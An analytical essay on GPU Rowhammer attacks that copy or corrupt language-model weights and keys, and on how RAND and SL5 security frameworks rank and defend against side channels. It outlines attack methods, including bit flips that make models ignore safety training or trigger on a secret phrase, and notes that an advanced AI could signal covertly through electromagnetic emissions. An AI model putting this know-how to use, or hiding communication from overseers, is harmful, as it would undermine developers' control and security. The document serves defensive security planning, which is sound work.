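Lin and colleagues used GPUBreach to copy the weights of open language models with about 7 billion weights each. Copying roughly 16 gigabytes took a minute and a half. At that speed, a 525-gigabyte copy of Mistral Large 4 would take about 49 minutes, though a thief would still have to get the file out of the data center. The researchers used the weights only to identify each model's family, and left rebuilding a working model for future research. Rebuilding a model from a complete copy of the memory should be much easier than recovering its weights from a side channel.

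They also stole private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, while reading the whole memory took more than ten seconds. They therefore narrowed the search to about 100 pages, watched for a change in free memory that showed the victim had started, and read only those pages. This recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 runs.

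A model's decryption key would more likely be in the main processor's memory, but GPUBreach can reach that memory too. The driver, which runs on the main processor, trusts messages from the GPU. By falsifying the length of one message, the attacker makes the driver overwrite its own data and gains full administrator rights. Without confidential computing, those rights are enough to read the weights and any keys.

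Two other groups gained control of GPU memory through its page tables. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 GPUs and found that nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable. Their attack gives an ordinary user's program read and write access to all GPU and CPU memory. GeForge instead corrupts the directory that points to the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports that GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000.

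Accounts of both attacks describe general control of memory but no theft of a particular model or key. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that GPUBreach, unlike the other two, works even when the computer's IOMMU is on. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach.

### Getting past error correction

All of these attacks needed ECC to be off, but GPUThor, published in September 2026, works with it on. Earlier attacks spent much of their time on decoy rows, accessing them as often as the rows next to the target. GPUThor accesses the rows next to the target much more often than the decoys, and does so when the memory's built-in defense isn't monitoring accesses. On the A6000, it produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer 14 months earlier.

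With that many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor on an A6000 with ECC on, and in four banks they found 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct and one triple flip that it missed. They used both kinds to take over the machine. After a detected error, the driver takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the GPU's programs, which is long enough to exploit a corrupted page table if the IOMMU is off. The attack using the undetected error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the driver didn't shut the programs down.

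The attacker needed about four days to find suitable bit flips and then less than two minutes to use them. An alert operator might notice a surge in corrected errors during the search, but the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

| Attack | ECC | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues | Off | Five image classifiers reduced to guessing |
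| GDDRHammer, Hu and colleagues | Off | Read and write access to all GPU and main memory |
| GeForge, as reported by Tom's Hardware | Off | Read and write access to GPU memory |
| GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues | Off | Complete weights of small language models, some private keys and control of the machine |
| GPUThor, Lin and colleagues | On | Repeated crashes and control of the machine |

### What a saboteur has to know

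Damaging a model at random requires the least knowledge of it. The attacker in GPUHammer needed access to the victim's GPU and a suitable bit flip, but no knowledge of the weights. The damage is easy to notice because the model starts producing nonsense.

The damage would be slightly harder to notice in a mixture-of-experts model. In Mistral Large 4, each expert handles about one token in 32, so a bad weight in one expert would leave most tokens unaffected at first. But a 100-token reply would have about a 96% chance of using that expert at least once, assuming tokens are spread evenly and independently across experts.

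An attacker with GPUBreach's access can also corrupt the software that runs the model. Lin and colleagues disabled a single instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the accuracy of all five of their image classifiers fell to about 0.1%. Running times changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights would not detect the attack, because it leaves them intact, but any user would notice the wrong answers.

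The attacker has to know which software versions the victim runs, so that he can look for a suitable instruction on his own machine. Disabling instructions at random didn't work in 1,000 attempts, but a systematic search that repeatedly ruled out large parts of the code found a suitable one in under two hours.

Targeted misbehavior, such as obeying harmful requests or failing only when the model sees a secret phrase, is more dangerous because the model otherwise seems to work normally. GPUBreach cites earlier research that used Rowhammer on a GPU to make language models ignore their safety training, which took at most 25 bit flips according to that paper's title. To choose the right bits, an attacker would normally need the weights so that he could test the effect of each change. If the model is closed, he would have to steal them first. GPUBreach could in principle provide both the weights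 and a way to change them.

A denial-of-service attack requires no knowledge of the model. When ECC detects an error it can't repair on an A6000, every program on the GPU stops until someone resets it. GPUThor caused about one such error an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that this would take a cloud server offline for about five and a half hours a day, since each recovery takes around 20 minutes. After 18 hours, the GPU had used up the spare rows in one memory bank and flagged itself as defective. The researchers note that a dishonest owner could use the attack to claim a free replacement.

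### High-bandwidth memory and dedicated machines

None of these attacks flipped a bit on the kind of GPU that runs a frontier model. Data-center accelerators such as the A100 and H100 use stacked memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, and GPUThor produced none on the HBM GPUs its researchers tested.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an older generation, began to flip after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with about 12,300 for the A6000's memory. They suggest that the A100 may defend better against the patterns they tried, or that its built-in error correction may have hidden single flips. GDDR6 also looked fairly resistant in 2025, when the best attack found only eight flips. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA has said in a security notice that GPUs from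 several generations may be affected, including the data-center generations Hopper and Blackwell.

NVIDIA's server GPUs from the A100 onward can limit the damage by confining an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, so a crash wouldn't necessarily stop other programs. This doesn't help when the error correction misses a triple flip.

On a dedicated machine, no other customer shares the victim's GPU. Confidential computing also assigns a whole GPU to one customer, and a feature called MIG divides a GPU's memory between customers so that they don't share banks. Lin and colleagues say confidential computing and MIG would each stop GPUHammer attacks on another customer's data. The GPUBreach paper lists GPUBreach's effect under either arrangement as unknown.

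However, GPUBreach and GPUThor can also take over a machine with only one customer. The attacker needs permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU. In a frontier developer's data center, that could be a researcher whose account can use the weights but not read them, or an intruder who has compromised a software library. If these attacks ever work on HBM, they could let either of them copy the weights. A customer who only sends prompts is in a much weaker position, because he can't choose which memory rows the GPU accesses.

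Integrity checks are a good defense against damaged weights, though they don't stop an attacker who only reads memory. If eight GPUs share a 525-gigabyte model, each holds about 66 gigabytes, which a modern data-center GPU can read in a few hundredths of a second. Computing a checksum would take longer, but an operator could still do it regularly. The operator should also check the program code, given what GPUBreach did to cuBLAS.

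### Easier ways to sabotage a model

An attacker who can write to the weight files has little reason to use Rowhammer. They can change any weight, test the result beforehand and make the model misbehave only in the situations they choose. Every server that loads the altered files then runs the altered model. A Rowhammer bit flip affects one running copy, perhaps out of a thousand, and disappears when the operator reloads the weights.

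Developers can protect weight files by signing them and having each server check the signature before loading them. This doesn't help if an attacker corrupts the model before the developer signs it. An attacker could do this by adding harmful examples to the training data, possibly without access to any of the developer's machines.

Banerjee and colleagues list poisoned training data and malicious software packages alongside bit flips as ways to attack an AI system. They add that many systems look up facts in a database that constantly takes in new entries, so an attacker can change the answers by corrupting the database instead of the weights. They don't rank these methods by difficulty, but most don't require a particular type of memory or sharing the victim's GPU.

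Rowhammer makes more sense for an attacker who can run programs on a GPU but has no permission to change the model. This is mainly a customer sharing a rented GPU with GDDR6 memory, where hardware attacks have so far done more to corrupt models than to copy large ones. Even there, GPUBreach weakens the case for treating corruption as the main concern, because the same bit flips that damage a model can let the attacker read all of it. That case doesn't generally hold for frontier models on dedicated machines with HBM, because nobody has publicly shown such an attack on that hardware and a saboteur has easier options.

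## How security frameworks rank side channels

RAND's 2024 report treats side channels mainly as a threat from states. It estimates that other attackers have little chance of using one, so it recommends defenses against them only at the top two of its five security levels. More recent plans for stopping the strongest states call for early work on shielding and tamper-resistant chips, because both take years to prepare.

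### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by the resources behind them, which it calls operational capacity (OC). Each class includes all the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
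| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

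An insider usually has far less money and skill than a criminal group but starts with access to the developer's systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations reach OC5.

### How 38 attacks got their scores

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them, from exploiting unpatched software to a military takeover. It included a method if there was a known precedent, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts described cases that aren't public. Side channels have well-known precedents, but against cipher machines, not AI models. RAND drew on ATLAS, a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the American nonprofit MITRE, but made its own list to concentrate on the theft of weights.

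The experts then estimated how likely a single operation from each class was to succeed with each method. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives RAND's scores for side channels and some of the alternatives.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking through physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
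| Model extraction through queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The difference between side channels and other attacks is largest for OC3, the category for criminal groups and insiders. These attackers have at most a 20% chance of succeeding with a side channel, but a 60% to 80% chance with a bribe or a new software flaw. Even for the strongest states, side channels are among the nine attacks that score 3 or less, while the other 29 score 4 or 5.

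RAND's estimate of a 40% to 60% chance for the strongest states covers something much easier than copying a whole model through a side channel, which Rakin considers practically impossible. RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, so using a side channel to steal one useful password would count. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with only SL1 protections, which are much weaker than a frontier developer should have.

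RAND points out that repeated attempts improve an attacker's overall chances. If each attempt had a 30% chance, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. But attempts to use a side channel probably aren't independent, because if the target's chips leak too little information, all ten will fail.

The scores are also less exact than they look. RAND describes them as rough averages of expert opinions, some of which were given as ranges or comments instead of numbers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the side-channel score may depend on a few people. Those who did comment disagreed especially strongly, and an average can hide that disagreement. For example, an average of 2 for OC4 could result from half of them scoring it 1 and the other half 3, with nobody choosing 2.

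RAND also overruled experts when public evidence contradicted them, for example when an expert called an attack infeasible for a class of attackers that had already carried it out. This seems reasonable, but it mostly raises estimates of feasibility, since public evidence can show that an attack is feasible much more easily than that it isn't.

RAND puts each defense in the lowest security level whose matching attacker class scores above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribes first score above 1 at OC3 and side channels at OC4, so defenses against them start at SL3 and SL4 respectively. Side channels are one of nine attacks in the table that score above 1 only for OC4 or OC5, along with armed break-ins and getting a spy hired as an employee, although RAND's text gives the number as eight.

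### What each level asks for

Each security level includes everything in the levels below it. The table lists the measures that matter most for attacks on hardware.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures relevant to hardware attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | A cloud provider's ordinary physical security, and encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | OC2 | Guarded data centers, and encryption keys kept in a key management system |
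| SL3 | OC3 | Dedicated machines for weights and keys, and regular searches for intruders and devices |
| SL4 | OC4 | Separate rooms, simple protection against emanations, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | OC5 | An isolated network or sealed hardware, specific measures against side channels, and facilities fit for top-secret material |

SL4 is the first level that mentions TEMPEST attacks, and RAND asks only for protection against the simplest of them. Machines that hold weights must not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or sit near a thin wall bordering an untrusted space. A cloud provider that can't give the developer a separate room doesn't meet the standard. Developers must also remove or disable parts the machines don't need, such as cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi antennas.

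Confidential computing also enters at SL4. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though the GPU versions were still immature in 2024. RAND sets three conditions for using it to protect weights:

- The protected environment must resist physical attacks.
- It must generate the key that encrypts the weights and never let that key out.
- It must run only audited, signed code that returns the model's answers and nothing else.

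Current products don't meet the first condition, since Intel's and AMD's threat models exclude attacks with the memory interposers that researchers used in 2025. The second condition, that the key never leaves the protected environment, would prevent an outside key service from sending it to an attacker with a forged attestation. But the developer still has to send the weights to that environment the first time, and an attacker could try to use a forged attestation to receive them then.

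SL5 adds measures that RAND explicitly describes as defenses against side channels. Where the protected machines connect to the outside, dedicated hardware adds noise and time delays. A model's response time must also not depend on the values of its weights. This would rule out shortcuts such as skipping multiplications by zero, which can reveal where the zeros are.

These measures do little against a probe held at the chip. Noise on an external connection doesn't change the chip's own electromagnetic field, and a calculation that always takes the same time can still draw different amounts of power. RAND's measures don't include masking or shuffling inside the accelerator, the two defenses that researchers have proposed against close-range attacks. SL5's rules are instead meant to keep the attacker away from the chip. Nobody may work on the system alone, and staff frequently (for example,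 weekly) inspect every device in the isolated network for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables.

For models that serve users, RAND wants developers to build a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules are sealed devices that use a secret key without revealing it. The new kind would hold a model's weights, run the model and allow limited retraining, but have no way to output the weights. A tamperproof enclosure would protect it from probes. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and said that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

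The experts disagreed most about these top levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every class of attacker, which would mean developers need no special defenses against side channels. Others said no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In that case, such defenses would still be worth having against OC4 operations, but they wouldn't keep the weights safe from the strongest states.

### Secrets small enough to leak

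IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size, but lists covert channels among the ways they might leave a data center. An attacker sets up a covert channel on purpose, for example by making a machine vary its power draw to encode a message. Unlike accidental leakage, the signal can include error correction and carry data in usable form, but the attacker must already have broken into the machine.

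A developer's research ideas are much smaller than its model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2024 framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five matching security levels. The insights are valuable because algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

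A description of a new training method might fit in 10 kilobytes, which even the weakest radio signal considered earlier, at about 3 bits per second, could carry in about eight hours. But an accelerator's emissions reflect the arithmetic it performs and don't contain that description, so an eavesdropper would do better to target a researcher's screen or a meeting room.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include rooms with emanation shielding among the measures for their two highest security levels. But the experts they consulted were more worried about people, and rated human intelligence gathering and other non-cyber risks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee who says too much at a conference can reveal a valuable technique to an attacker with no special equipment.

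A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. Such a company would have separate, guarded rooms for its servers but few barriers to eavesdropping in its offices.

### Shielding in the SL5 draft standard

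The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead. It lists side channels among the main threats, alongside insiders, supply-chain attacks, physical intrusion, network attacks and inputs designed to mislead a model.

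Thiergart and colleagues base the building on US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. Radio shielding surrounds the protected area, and equipment on the power supply stops anyone from reading the machines' activity off the power line. Walls muffle sound, there are windows only where safety codes require them, and staff can't bring in wireless devices. Two authorized people must be present at all times, which would make it harder for a technician to install a probe unnoticed.

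Inside the shielded building, machines that process the most sensitive models also sit in shielded racks. The racks must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power, at every frequency from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The signal in Kraken's antenna test falls well within that range. If the noise at the antenna stayed the same, the test's estimated 11 hours of recording would become about 13 million years.

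A rack performs this well only with its door closed and its cables filtered, and it offers no protection against a probe already inside. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want tamper protection around the parts of the chip where weights are unencrypted, including the compute cores and memory. The chip might erase its secrets when it detects an intrusion. Tamper protection addresses the published close-range attacks better than SL5's noise and delays do, because nearly all of those attacks required someone to expose the chip or its power circuit.

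The draft also gives a reason for shielding that is unrelated to espionage. An advanced AI model could vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. The same shielded racks would block this covert channel, though Thiergart and colleagues do not demonstrate that a model could create one.

The protected network has no connection to the outside world, so a developer couldn't sell public access to a model kept there. The draft is mainly for a company whose models are close to automating AI research and are worth more for internal use than as a product. A developer that makes its money by serving its best model to millions of people would need something like RAND's sealed device instead.

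### Promises that depend on the attacker

Some developers have published policies that tie their safety measures to what a model can do. RAND cites the 2023 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It notes that such policies often define their levels by the attackers a model should be safe from, but in 2024 did not yet include concrete security plans.

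Which attackers a developer promises to stop largely determines whether its policy covers side channels, even if the policy never mentions them. Under RAND's entry rule, a developer that promises to stop criminal groups and insiders needs SL3, which has no specific measures against emanations. A promise to stop ordinary state operations would require SL4, which includes separate rooms and confidential computing.

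Security staff from several developers have at least discussed stronger measures. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind for contributing, but say that contributing doesn't imply endorsing the draft. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees with RAND about who the threat comes from, and says physical attacks and emanations become more relevant once a data center has to defend against sophisticated states.

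### Where the ranking holds up

Frameworks seem right to rank side channels low for direct theft of weights, because no public experiment has recovered more than a small part of a large model this way. A developer that hasn't limited who can read its weights would gain very little from shielded racks.

The ranking is weaker on key theft because RAND has one row for all side channels. That row combines reading a trillion weights off a chip, which may be impossible, with stealing a short key, which researchers have done many times. Separate rows would probably have given weight theft a much lower score and key theft a higher one.

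Events since 2024 also suggest that the OC3 score is too low for key theft. The interposer in TEE.fail cost less than $1,000, which an amateur could afford, though building it took expert knowledge. A technician at a cloud provider counts as an OC3 insider and may have both physical access and control of the operating system. The attack could be classed as a side channel or as breaking through physical hardware security, but RAND scores both at 1 for OC3.

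Raising that score to 2 would move the relevant defenses from SL4 to SL3. The effect would be limited because SL3 doesn't include confidential computing, so an operator with full control of the machine could steal the weights without an interposer. The cheap attacks matter more at SL4, where the developer relies on confidential computing to prevent the operator from accessing the weights.

RAND's scores for distillation are another reason for caution. RAND gives the strongest states only a 40% to 60% chance of success, the same as for side channels, although a company can buy billions of tokens of a model's answers for tens of thousands of dollars. RAND marks distillation and the other AI-specific attacks, but not side channels, as likely to change quickly. Yet the first extraction of weights from a GPU's Tensor Cores and the first cheap taps on current server memory both came after the report.

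### Defenses that take years to build

A ranking by likelihood shows which defenses a developer needs first, but the developer may have to start on some lower-ranked defenses earlier because they take longer to put in place. A developer can require stronger passwords within weeks, but a building's shielding has to be planned before construction begins, and a security feature has to be in a chip's design before the manufacturer makes it.

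Suppose a developer wants SL5 protection by January 2029 and a shielded data center takes three years to build. The developer would have had to start construction in January 2026, even if it hadn't finished SL3. If it waited until it finished SL3 and SL4 in, say, mid-2027, the data center would not be ready until mid-2030.

RAND generally advises developers to finish one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. But it makes an exception when a developer must climb several levels within a few years, since that developer may have to start the slowest measures early. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly tell organizations that may need the highest levels to plan their buildings, personnel programs and supply-chain checks now.

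Thiergart and colleagues argue that developers must approach chip manufacturers during the design stage, since nobody can influence a finished chip. The Task Force also plans to build prototypes and propose research partnerships with government agencies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the White House to coordinate work toward SL5 over two to three years, covering hardware, facilities, software, people and operations. It notes that software flaws cause a large share of data intrusions, so early work on hardware shouldn't replace fixing software.

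There are reasonable objections to starting early. The money could go to defenses against attacks that are already happening, and side channels may never become a practical way to steal weights. A developer might also design its shielding around today's attacks, then face different ones in 2029.

The last two objections are weaker than they seem because most of the slow measures also protect against other attacks. Tamper protection on accelerators would hinder someone trying to tap the memory as well as someone holding a probe. Encrypted links between chips stop a technician from copying data off a cable. Shielding is the most specialized of the slow measures, but it also protects keys and blocks covert channels, so it is useful even if nobody learns to read a trillion weights from radio emissions.

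Developers may also be able to add some shielding later. MIRI proposes retrofitting existing data centers with defenses that would stop operators from secretly sending data past the monitoring devices of inspectors enforcing an international agreement on AI. If those defenses work, a developer could wait longer before paying for a fully shielded building. In the meantime, it could reserve space and power for shielded racks, which should cost much less than installing them. But developers can't add tamper protection inside a chip after it is made, so negotiating with chipmakers is the most urgent part of the work.
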